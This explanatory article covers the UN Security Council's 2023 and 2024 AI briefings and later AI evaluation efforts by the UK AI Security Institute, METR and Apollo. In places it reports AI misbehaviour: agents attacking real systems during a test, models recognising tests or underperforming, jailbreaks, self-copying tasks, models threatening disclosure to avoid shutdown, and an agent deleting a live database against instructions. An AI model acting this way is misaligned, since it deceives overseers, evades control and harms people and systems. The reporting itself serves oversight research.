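# AI Researchers' Briefings to the UN Security Council, 2023–2024

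## How the Security Council came to hear AI experts

The United Nations Security Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence on 18 July 2023. It heard Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. On 19 December 2024 it returned to the subject and heard Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist of Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University. All four were briefers, people from outside the Council who inform its members at the start of a meeting. Clark argued that governments must be able to test AI systems, and Zeng warned that AI could cause human extinction. LeCun saw no evidence of existential risk from the AI of the day, while Li mostly wanted governments to invest in research. The Council adopted nothing at either meeting.

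### What the Council can decide

The Charter, the UN's founding treaty, gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats. The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Five of those ten seats change hands every January. Between Clark and Zeng's briefing and LeCun and Li's, Algeria, Guyana, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and South Korea replaced Albania, Brazil, Gabon, Ghana and the United Arab Emirates.

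A resolution is the Council's strongest instrument. It needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a text but is willing to let it pass abstains, which does not count as a veto. Member states must carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council can use a resolution to impose sanctions or authorise force, though in many resolutions it only makes recommendations.

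A presidential statement has less legal weight than a resolution. All fifteen members must agree on the text without a vote, so an elected member can hold it up as easily as a permanent member can. The president of the Council then reads it out. In May 2021, the Council used one to support new technology for peacekeeping missions.

Many Security Council meetings end without a formal outcome. Members read out their positions, and the UN publishes a verbatim record. Britain planned the first AI meeting this way. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a forecast from an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, includes the line "No outcome is anticipated." Because such a meeting gives the permanent members nothing to veto, the Council could discuss AI even though the war in Ukraine had bitterly divided it.

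### How a presidency sets up a meeting

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members in English alphabetical order. Under the *Provisional Rules of Procedure of the Security Council* (1946), the president calls a meeting whenever he or she thinks one is necessary, and must call one if any member asks. Most of a month's programme is inherited business, such as regular briefings on particular wars and the renewal of peacekeeping mandates. The presiding government can also add one or two meetings on subjects it chooses, which diplomats call signature events. Its foreign minister often comes to chair them, and its ambassador presents the programme to journalists early in the month.

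Before a signature event, the presidency circulates a concept note, a short paper that explains the reason for the meeting and lists questions for members to address. The note is not binding, so members can ignore the questions or attack them, as Russia's ambassador did with the American note in December 2024.

The presidency also proposes the briefers, but the whole Council formally decides whether to invite them (Sievers and Daws, 2020, *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer*). Under rule 39 of the provisional rules, the Council may invite UN officials or "other persons, whom it considers competent for the purpose", to give it information or other assistance. If a member objects and asks for a vote, the invitation needs nine votes in favour, and no permanent member can veto it because the question is procedural.

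Such votes are rare. By October 2020 the Council had voted down only three invitations under rule 39: to a Namibian political party in 1981, to a representative of separatists in Ukraine in 2018, and to José Bustani, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, whom Russia had proposed for a meeting on Syria while it was president of the Council. Bustani got three votes. Sievers and Daws note that the Council had never before refused to hear a briefer proposed by its president. Russia's ambassador instead read out Bustani's remarks as part of his own speech. At both meetings with AI briefers, the president read out two names and moved on without a vote.

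An invitation lets a briefer address the Council, but only Council members can vote. A state invited because a matter affects its interests may submit a draft resolution, which goes to a vote if a Council member requests it. The rules contain no such provision for individuals. So when Zeng suggested in July 2023 that the Council consider a working group on AI, a member state would have had to take up the idea for the Council to act on it.

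The July 2023 meeting was also short. Britain scheduled ninety minutes for UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the two briefers and fifteen member states to speak, or five minutes each. Only Council members and briefers took part, because both AI meetings were briefings rather than open debates, in which other UN member states can also ask to speak.

Under Rule 39, the Council alone judges whether a briefer is competent, and no scientific body nominates anyone. The choice of briefers therefore reflects the presidency's preferences more than the field's. The British government chose Clark and Zeng, and the United States chose LeCun and Li.

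Both meetings took place under "Maintenance of international peace and security", a standing agenda item that presidencies use for subjects that do not concern one particular country or conflict. Britain and the United States therefore did not have to persuade the other members to make AI a permanent subject of the Council. Using this item also meant that the next presidency had no obligation to continue the discussion, although South Korea used it again for [a further debate on AI in September 2025].

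### Before the first meeting

Council members had already discussed AI informally on 17 May 2021, when China, which held the presidency that month, convened an online Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies. These meetings, named after the Venezuelan ambassador Diego Arria, let one or more Council members gather colleagues and outside speakers without the Council's formal procedure. Members had used the format several times since 2016 to discuss cyberattacks.

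China organised the 2021 meeting with Kenya and Mexico, then fellow Council members, and in cooperation with Egypt, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021) lists the expected speakers as two senior UN officials and Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The organisers' concept note covered AI, digital technology, biotechnology and new materials, and defined emerging technologies as ones "whose development and application are still largely unrealized". The organisers were mainly worried about military uses, especially by terrorists, and proposed that the Council pay more attention to these technologies when dealing with issues already on its agenda.

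The meeting was "raising eyebrows in diplomatic circles", according to *China's Agenda for May* (2021), an article on PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN. China normally prefers to keep broad themes such as climate change and human rights away from the Council. Megan Roberts, in *The UN Security Council Tackles Emerging Technologies*, read the initiative as expressing China's view that states should set the rules for technology. Speakers were divided between those who treated digital policy as a matter for governments alone and those who wanted companies, researchers and civil society involved. This disagreement is relevant to the later AI briefings because two of the four briefers worked for companies. Roberts observed that the meeting could not lead to a resolution because it was informal, though countries agreed that the Council would return to the subject.

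The Security Council held formal meetings on cybersecurity in June 2021, technology in peacekeeping that August, and technology and security in May 2022, but none was about AI alone. In July 2023, China said it had been the first to bring technologies such as AI to the Council's attention. At the same meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres thanked Britain for the Council's first debate on AI. These claims are compatible because China was referring to an informal meeting about several technologies, while Guterres meant a formal meeting about AI.

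Governments had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, for much longer in Geneva. Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. In 2018 and 2019, the parties to the treaty agreed on guiding principles, one of which holds that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not law, and in July 2023 Guterres wanted states to negotiate a binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that work without human control. Governments that doubted whether AI belonged in the Security Council could point to the Geneva talks as an obvious alternative, although the talks covered only weapons and had little relevance to other AI systems such as chatbots.

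By 2023 governments were talking about chatbots. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Guterres said that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while printed books took more than fifty years to become widely available across Europe. AI no longer fitted China's 2021 definition, which described technologies still largely unrealised.

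### The British meeting of July 2023

Britain held the presidency in July 2023, while its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was trying to make the country a centre of international work on AI safety. The government had published a white paper on AI regulation in March, and in June Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety for later in the year. James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, said in PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023) that Britain wanted "a serious discussion" of opportunities and risks, and of how international cooperation could promote safe use.

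Barbara Woodward, the ambassador, gave journalists more concrete reasons on 3 July. She said that humanity "stands on the precipice of this gigantic technological leap forward" and that no country could manage it alone. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*, she singled out the dangers of unregulated autonomous weapons and of AI controlling nuclear weapons. She also thought AI could narrow the gap between developing and developed countries.

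Woodward annexed her concept note to the *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023), which she signed four days before the meeting and which was issued as UN document S/2023/528. She began the note by describing how developers had moved from AI built for one task to models that could perform many. She then gave about as much room to benefits as to risks. AI might help the UN monitor ceasefires in real time, clear mines, enforce sanctions and forecast where people would flee. The risks included cyberattacks, disinformation, the design of weapons of mass destruction, and the hijacking of poorly secured AI systems. She also mentioned warnings by leading experts that more general AI, which nobody had yet developed, could endanger humanity.

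Woodward proposed a modest role for the Council. Members could champion useful applications, offer experts a platform, affirm the importance of cooperation, and take account of AI when they wrote mandates and resolutions. She asked them how to promote safe and responsible development, how to use AI in the UN's peace work, and how the Council could better monitor and prevent the risk that AI would make conflicts worse. Only the last question touches on what the Council exists to do. The note contained no draft text and did not propose a follow-up.

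Britain also used the meeting to promote the autumn summit. A UK government press release from that day, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation*, presented the meeting as a step towards the summit and described the size of the British AI industry. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired the session and announced the summit again in his national statement.

At the beginning of July, Security Council Report still expected the briefers to be Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. By the time the concept note appeared, Clark and Zeng had replaced them. Clark had co-founded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2021. He worked on AI policy rather than laboratory research, and had earlier been a technology journalist and then policy director at OpenAI.

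Zeng was a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he directed a laboratory for brain-inspired AI. He also co-directed a Chinese-British research centre on AI ethics.

### The American meeting of December 2024

Seventeen months later, the United States held the Council's presidency and made a meeting on AI the second of its two signature events, after one on women's role in peacebuilding, according to Security Council Report (2024). Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, chaired the AI meeting. He had a month left in office because Donald Trump had won the presidential election in November.

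American diplomats wrote in their concept note that they wanted to build on the Council's earlier discussions of emerging technologies and on recent efforts by states to advance a global dialogue. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces four of the questions they put to members. Two broad questions concerned how to ensure responsible development and how to govern AI in a way that served peace while narrowing digital divides. A third concerned safeguards for military uses. In the fourth, the diplomats warned that states should reduce the risks of AI without creating "a patchwork of global governance" that might hamper innovation and keep the benefits from developing countries. The American note shows more concern about clumsy regulation than the British one. Woodward had asked what the Council could do, but these four questions were addressed to "member states"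 and "the international community" and did not mention the Council.

Blinken argued for a larger role for the Council. According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he said that the Council had adapted over the decades to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, and now had to do the same for AI. He said its members should "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI", and that the United States, as the home of the leading technology companies, had a responsibility to influence how AI developed. He could point to the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, adopted that March on an American proposal, and to an international network of government institutes for AI safety, which the United States had launched in November. Enforcing norms would require a resolution, but Blinken did not propose one.

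Both of his briefers worked in the United States. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for helping to develop the neural networks behind modern image recognition.

Li was a professor of computer science at Stanford and co-director of its Institute for Human-Centered AI, and she sat on a board that advises the UN Secretary-General on science. She worked on computer vision and was best known for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers used to train and compare their systems.

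## Jack Clark in July 2023: governments must be able to test AI systems

Clark addressed the Council by video, directly after Guterres. He argued that governments should not leave the development of AI to private companies, and that they first had to learn how to test what the companies built. By his own estimate, the text he put online differs from the Security Council's verbatim record by about twenty words. In the online text he called testing "the most useful thing we can work on", while the official record has "a useful thing".

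### From computers and data to political power

Clark began by recalling that a decade earlier DeepMind, a British company, had shown how to teach an AI system to play old computer games such as Pong and Space Invaders. By 2023, he said, developers were using the same techniques to build systems that beat military pilots in simulated air combat, stabilised the plasma in fusion reactors and designed semiconductor components. He expected companies to continue directing this progress because they had the computers, data and capital that such systems require. He counted his own employer, Anthropic, among these companies, listing its Claude alongside OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

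Clark thought AI threatened peace and security because people could misuse it and because nobody could fully predict how it would behave. He gave the example of a system that helps scientists understand biology but may also help someone make a biological weapon. He compared AI developers to people "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". Users find applications that the developers never foresaw, and a system can show subtle faults after release that nobody noticed while building it. He thought the small number of companies building these systems made the situation more fragile.

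He then asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of human labour rather than a specific technology. Customers can buy this labour at the speed of a computer, and it keeps getting cheaper and more capable. Clark argued that whoever sells a substitute for human work will gain political influence, and that only companies were then in a position to sell it. The analogy turns obscure technical questions into more familiar ones about a workforce, such as who may create an artificial expert in a given field, who may employ one, and which kinds of expert nobody should create. Clark called these "huge questions" and did not answer them.

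In the preface to the online version of his speech, *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, Clark explained why he devoted so much of a speech about safety to corporate influence. He thought that even if developers made AI perfectly safe, keeping power over it in a few hands might make society so unstable that the safety would matter little. He acknowledged that this view was controversial, since many people working on AI policy and safety gave the concentration of power a lower priority.

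### Why Clark put testing first

If AI is a kind of labour, it seems natural to test it as employers test workers. Emergency services and armed forces test people rigorously before and during their employment, and Clark asked why AI should be exempt. He was encouraged that the European Union, China, the United States and Britain had made testing part of their plans for AI.

Those plans relied on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do and how it behaves. Clark told the Council that there were no standards, or even best practices, for evaluating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Without good evaluations, governments would struggle to write rules that made developers accountable, and companies would keep an information advantage over them. He warned that the result could be regulatory capture, in which regulators serve the industry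 they are supposed to oversee. He did not explain how this would happen, but presumably a government that cannot check a company's claims about its product has to rely on them.

### Whether measurement gives a government power

The more modest of Clark's two claims about evaluation was that any sensible regulation would start with the ability to evaluate a system for a given capability or flaw. This is hard to dispute for rules that depend on what a model can do. A ban on models that help amateurs produce dangerous viruses, for example, would have little effect if officials could not identify those models. The claim is less convincing for other kinds of rules. A state can make developers pay for the damage their systems cause, or require them to report accidents, without testing the systems first.

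Clark's bolder claim was that robust evaluations would let governments hold companies accountable. His own comparison with human workers shows that evaluations must also have consequences. Medical examinations protect patients because a candidate who fails them may not practise as a doctor. An examiner who could only publish the marks would have much less influence. To control AI developers, a government therefore needs the right to inspect their models, to decide in advance which results are unacceptable, and to have the legal authority to delay or forbid a release. Clark, who had only about five minutes to speak, proposed none of these.

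Testing also does less about the concentration of power than about misuse and unpredictability. Even if a model passed every safety test, one company would still own its labour and rent it out, and a good result might help the company sell more of it. In his preface, Clark had treated the concentration of power as one of the two central issues of AI, so the testing he proposed to the Council addressed at most part of the problem he had described.

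### An AI executive on the regulation of AI

Clark worked for a company that any rules on frontier AI would affect. ClickOrlando's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the meeting, cited unnamed sceptics who thought regulation could favour wealthy companies that had entered the market early, such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because smaller competitors could not afford to comply. This was the usual objection to calls for regulation and was not aimed at Clark in particular. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also been calling for regulation.

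In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become the White House's "AI czar", made the charge against Anthropic by name. He was replying to a post in which Clark shared an essay that said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that he also held it mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was harming startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

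Clark and Sacks used the same phrase for nearly opposite dangers. Clark feared that governments would know too little to stand up to AI companies. Sacks thought that one AI company was frightening governments into adopting rules that would hurt its rivals.

In Clark's defense, he told the Council not to trust companies like his own. He asked governments to invest in tests, which would expose Anthropic's products to scrutiny along with everyone else's, and he did not ask them to restrict who could enter the market. This weakens the objection but does not fully answer it. One question he left open was who should be able to create and sell artificial experts, and a government could answer it with a licensing system that suited established firms. Putting measurement before regulation could also benefit a company that wanted to postpone binding rules.

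Anthropic could benefit from either early or late rules, so Clark's motives are weak evidence of whether he was right. It seems more useful to look at the statements others could check, such as whether standards for testing frontier AI existed. His choice of remedy deserves more caution, because he stressed evaluation and did not mention a power to block a release, which would have burdened his employer more. The same caution applies to LeCun, who recommended open models to the Council while working for a company that released them.

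Britain had at least paired Clark with an academic, Zeng, so the Council did not hear only from industry. UN bodies have remained open to Clark's advice since then, despite his industry position. He is now Anthropic's head of public benefit, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, lists him as a member of one of its commissions in *Commissioner — Jack Clark*.

### Government testing since 2023

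Within four months of Clark's briefing, Britain began to build the capacity he had asked for. Its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. The institute had studied more than thirty frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

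Some of the institute's work relates directly to Clark's biology example. Its researchers wrote over 280 open-ended questions on biology and gave them to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% on average. In 2022 the best models did worse than these experts, but models overtook the experts in early 2024 and later exceeded their scores by up to 60%. The institute also asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery, the production of live virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher for those who used frontier models than for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. In 2023 Clark could say only that a helpful system might also be a dangerous one. The institute has since measured part of that risk, though writing a feasible protocol is still a long way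 from making a weapon.

Its tests of other abilities found similarly fast progress:

| What the UK AI Security Institute tested | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Cybersecurity tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Simplified tasks in which a model copies itself to other computers | 5% (2023) | 60% (2025) |

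Models have improved further since then, so these figures are more useful for the pace of change than for the present level of ability.

The institute also tries to bypass the safeguards that developers build into their models, and it succeeded with every system it tested. Its testers took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours to find one for a next-generation model, an increase that the UK government described as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

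These results give ministers much better information than they had in 2023, but they do little to help the public hold a particular company to account, because the institute reports general trends and deliberately avoids comparing individual models or developers. The government says the report is not meant to recommend policy. The institute tests models both before and after release, and the UK government presents the work as a partnership in which developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. This partnership probably makes access easier, but it is very different from a system in which a company needs an inspector's approval.

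Clark's statement that there were not even best practices for testing AI systems is out of date. Testers now have established methods, and in June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released parts of its testing software for anyone to use. A month earlier, it had agreed to collaborate with its Australian counterpart on best practices for evaluation, which suggests that governments were still some way from a common standard.

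Testing also carries risks. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had taken sustained action against real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. The testers had given the agents internet access to provide them with the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems. The institute then paused its most dangerous cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

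### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Private organisations now do much of the testing that Clark wanted governments to pay for. The best known is METR, an American nonprofit that became independent of a research centre in late 2023. METR's *Updates* record that it secured about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026 and tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release that year.

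Evaluators have increasingly argued that testing a finished model is not enough. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the British evaluation company Apollo Research, argues for stationing outside evaluators within AI companies. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before anyone else can buy it. Safety also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo thinks that tests of the final version could not have caught a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Clark had spoken mainly of problems that appear once customers are using a system.

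In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it was commercially sensitive or might help malicious actors. Outsiders could examine this material and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

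METR published its first major findings from inside Anthropic in November. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Clark had told the Council about companies that would sell artificial labour to the world. If METR's guess is roughly right, a leading company also gains a great deal by using that labour itself.

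Readers outside Anthropic cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove details that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered. So the information advantage that Clark complained of has shrunk relative to a handful of evaluators, but much less relative to everyone else, including most governments.

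Gyges (2026) argued that such evaluators have very little power in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, an essay written a month before the October announcement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges replied that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. He also questioned METR's independence, noting that it had admitted some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

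METR's published judgements suggest that it does not simply approve what Anthropic does. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that a company report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too small a sample. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. Gyges's point about authority still holds, because METR can only publish its disagreement and hope that someone acts on it, whereas a bank supervisor can call on a regulator with legal powers. Legislators do sometimes at least listen, and METR's president submitted testimony on AI agent incidents to the US Senate in September 2026.

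OpenAI followed with a more limited programme. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo are to spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine attempts to control them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

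Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that it fell short of the promise, but was glad that OpenAI was doing it at all without being forced to. The pilot is an encouraging sign of OpenAI's willingness to cooperate. But because it is voluntary, the company largely decides how closely outsiders may look, which is the kind of dependence Clark wanted governments to escape.

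### Models that recognise a test

Clark did not mention evaluation awareness, a difficulty that has since become central to the field. Models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. OpenAI has acknowledged the problem in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model may detect unrealistic data or responses from its software tools, and then give the answers that evaluators expect.

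Job applicants also behave better at an interview than they might at work, and employers deal with this through references and probation. Clark's analogy allowed for something similar, since he had mentioned on-the-job testing as well as examinations. OpenAI now monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses automated auditors to search for misbehaviour. A model's ability to recognise tests is probably most a problem when the test measures how it tends to behave. A model that completes a difficult hacking task has shown that it can, even if it recognised the test, but polite and honest answers in a test it recognised are much weaker evidence of how it usually behaves. A poor result on a test of ability can mislead too, because the UK institute found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when testers told them to.

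Monitoring models while they run also has limits. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening.

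## Yi Zeng in July 2023: human control and the risk of extinction

Zeng spoke directly after Clark, who wanted governments to find out what AI systems can do. Zeng was more concerned with uses that people should never allow. He told the Council that he was giving his "personal view", so he did not claim to speak for the Chinese government, which had its own ambassador at the meeting, or for the state academy that employed him. He thought that the AI of the day understood nothing and that people should therefore keep important decisions for themselves. He also thought that AI could cause human extinction.

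Zeng started with uses of AI he approved of. He had found that most projects applying AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, concerned education or health care, and very few concerned biodiversity, climate or peace. He wanted more work on AI that detects disinformation and misunderstandings between governments, or that defends computer networks. His team had built software that looks for similarities and differences among UNESCO World Heritage Sites, and he concluded from it that cultures are less divided than people think.

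### Why AI should not decide for people

According to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, Zeng described current AI, including chatbots, as information-processing tools that "seem intelligent but have no real understanding". He concluded that people could not trust them as responsible agents in a decision. He said AI should not directly decide who lives and who dies, even though governments had not yet agreed on rules for autonomous weapons. He also opposed using it in diplomacy, especially in negotiations between states, because it might exploit and amplify human failings such as deception and distrust. He objected to chatbots writing "I think" and "I suggest" when the model contains no "I", and said AI should never pretend to be human.

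Someone responsible for a decision can explain it, recognise that it was wrong and accept the consequences. A system that does not understand death can do none of this, which is a good reason to keep a human accountable but does not show that the system decides badly. Collision-avoidance systems in airliners do not understand death either, yet pilots follow their instructions because the systems are reliable. Understanding probably matters most in situations that designers did not foresee, which are common in wars and negotiations.

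Zeng gave another reason in July 2026 at the World Peace Forum, a conference in Beijing. According to 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a Chinese news report headlined with his warning about extinction, he said that nobody could ever build an AI that was mathematically certain to be safe. He concluded that people should never let AI make their decisions. As a general rule this is too strict, since no human decision-maker is provably safe either. The rule is more convincing for irreversible decisions, such as a nuclear launch, because there would be no chance to learn from the system's mistakes.

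Zeng accepted the use of AI to assist people, as long as it did not replace their judgement. That distinction can be hard to maintain. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report that Zeng helped to lead and write for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. Students whose AI tutor could give direct answers did better in mathematics practice, but after the researchers took it away, they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had not used AI. A military or diplomatic adviser who relies on AI for years might likewise lose some of the skill needed to tell when it is wrong.

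### Control of weapons

Zeng said that human control of AI-enabled weapons had to be "adequate, effective and responsible". He did not define these words, but he gave cognitive overload as one example of what to avoid. This happens when a system presents more information than its operator can take in. An operator given fifty possible targets, with a few seconds to consider each, would still press the button but could not really judge whether the machine was right.

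A rule that a human must approve every strike would therefore not satisfy Zeng by itself. Armed forces would also have to limit how many recommendations a system makes and how quickly, losing some of the speed they buy AI for. Zeng did not discuss this loss of speed. He also asked governments to stop AI-enabled weapons from spreading, because he thought people were very likely to abuse them.

He was strictest about nuclear weapons, saying that humans should always make the final decision to use them. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed this principle in November 2024. A boy had once asked Zeng whether an AI-assisted nuclear bomb could save humanity by destroying or diverting an approaching asteroid. Zeng thought the idea risky and scientifically doubtful, but much better than using AI to help countries attack each other.

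### Two reasons to fear extinction

Zeng told the Council that "both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of causing human extinction". In the near term, he said, people have no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses without even knowing what life and death mean. In the long term, he said, nobody has given a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses human intelligence, any practical reason to protect humanity, and finding one might take decades.

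Zeng's own text of the briefing, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023), differs slightly from the official record. In it he warned of AI "replacing" humankind as well as causing its extinction, which suggests that he may also have been thinking of AI gradually taking over what people do.

Glenn (2023), in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*, complained that nobody at the meeting distinguished between narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, although Zeng mentioned superintelligence. The distinction would have helped Zeng's listeners, because he was talking about two very different kinds of machine.

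### Whether AI without understanding could be so dangerous

Zeng evidently sees no contradiction between saying that AI is not truly intelligent and saying that it might wipe out humanity. In one slide of *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he asks what to do about machines that only seem intelligent and "may be Very Risky".

The two claims fit together if he uses "intelligent" in a narrow sense. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that knowledge comes from understanding, and understanding from thinking. Borrowing from Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", they add that a machine can think only if its makers give it a sense of self. By this definition, a program could outperform every human at a task and still not be intelligent. But the harm it can do depends on its abilities and what it has access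 to. A virus, for example, kills people by exploiting weaknesses in their immune systems without understanding anything.

On this reading, the lack of understanding adds to the near-term danger. People who know what death is may hesitate before killing, whereas a tool carries on. In a lecture in November 2025, summarised in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, Zeng imagined an AI that was ordered to finish a huge calculation whatever the consequences and eliminated humans to monopolise their computers. He then described what he called a "true case", in which a military AI tried to attack an officer who wanted to stop it. The summary gives no source for this case, which closely resembles a story that an American air force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told in 2023 and soon withdrew, saying it was a thought experiment. It should therefore not count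 as evidence. The World Internet Conference gives a better documented, though far smaller, example from July 2025, when an AI agent deleted a company's live database after its user had asked it to pause changes to the code.

Zeng thinks of superintelligence differently. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he said that artificial general intelligence would still be a tool, even at human level, while a superintelligence would be a life-like entity with its own consciousness. The phrase "not truly intelligent" therefore applies only to the tools. The distinction also explains why he gave the Council two separate reasons for concern. People need protection from a tool because they can't reason with it, while an entity that thinks for itself could have reasons to spare them.

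Zeng's statement that AI has no real understanding is still in some tension with the same 2025 paper. There, he and his colleagues cite research showing that language models can comprehend false beliefs in others and induce them, which most people would call a kind of understanding. Zeng could reply that this does not require a self, but then we can infer little from his statement about what AI can do. A diplomat who heard it in 2023 might easily have concluded that AI was less dangerous than he meant.

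### What the extinction argument leaves unproved

Zeng's near-term argument doesn't explain how exploiting human weaknesses would lead to extinction. Fraudsters already exploit them without endangering the species. To cause extinction, AI would have to manipulate people into doing something that killed everyone and that nobody could stop in time. Zeng's remarks on diplomacy and nuclear weapons suggest one route, in which AI deepens distrust between nuclear powers until they go to war. But he did not make this connection, and he called AI-assisted nuclear attacks potentially catastrophic for civilisation, which is a weaker claim than extinction.

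There is now better evidence that AI can exploit people. The World Internet Conference cites an FBI warning that criminals have used AI-generated voices since April 2025 to impersonate senior American officials. It also cites Anthropic's experiments in fictional companies, where models from several developers threatened to disclose sensitive information to avoid being replaced or shut down. The second example is closer to Zeng's fear because nobody told the models to make threats, although researchers had designed the situation. Neither example comes close to showing how humans would go extinct.

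The same report makes more cautious claims than Zeng did in 2023. It treats crime, disinformation and failures in critical systems as the most pressing problems, and describes the conditions that could trigger an existential catastrophe as "insufficiently understood". The report is a collective work, so Zeng may not agree with every sentence. His own statements have also varied. In February 2026 he said in an interview that developers could handle short-term risks properly by repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating their models. In July he said again that people had found no way, in the short term, to keep AI from exploiting their weaknesses.

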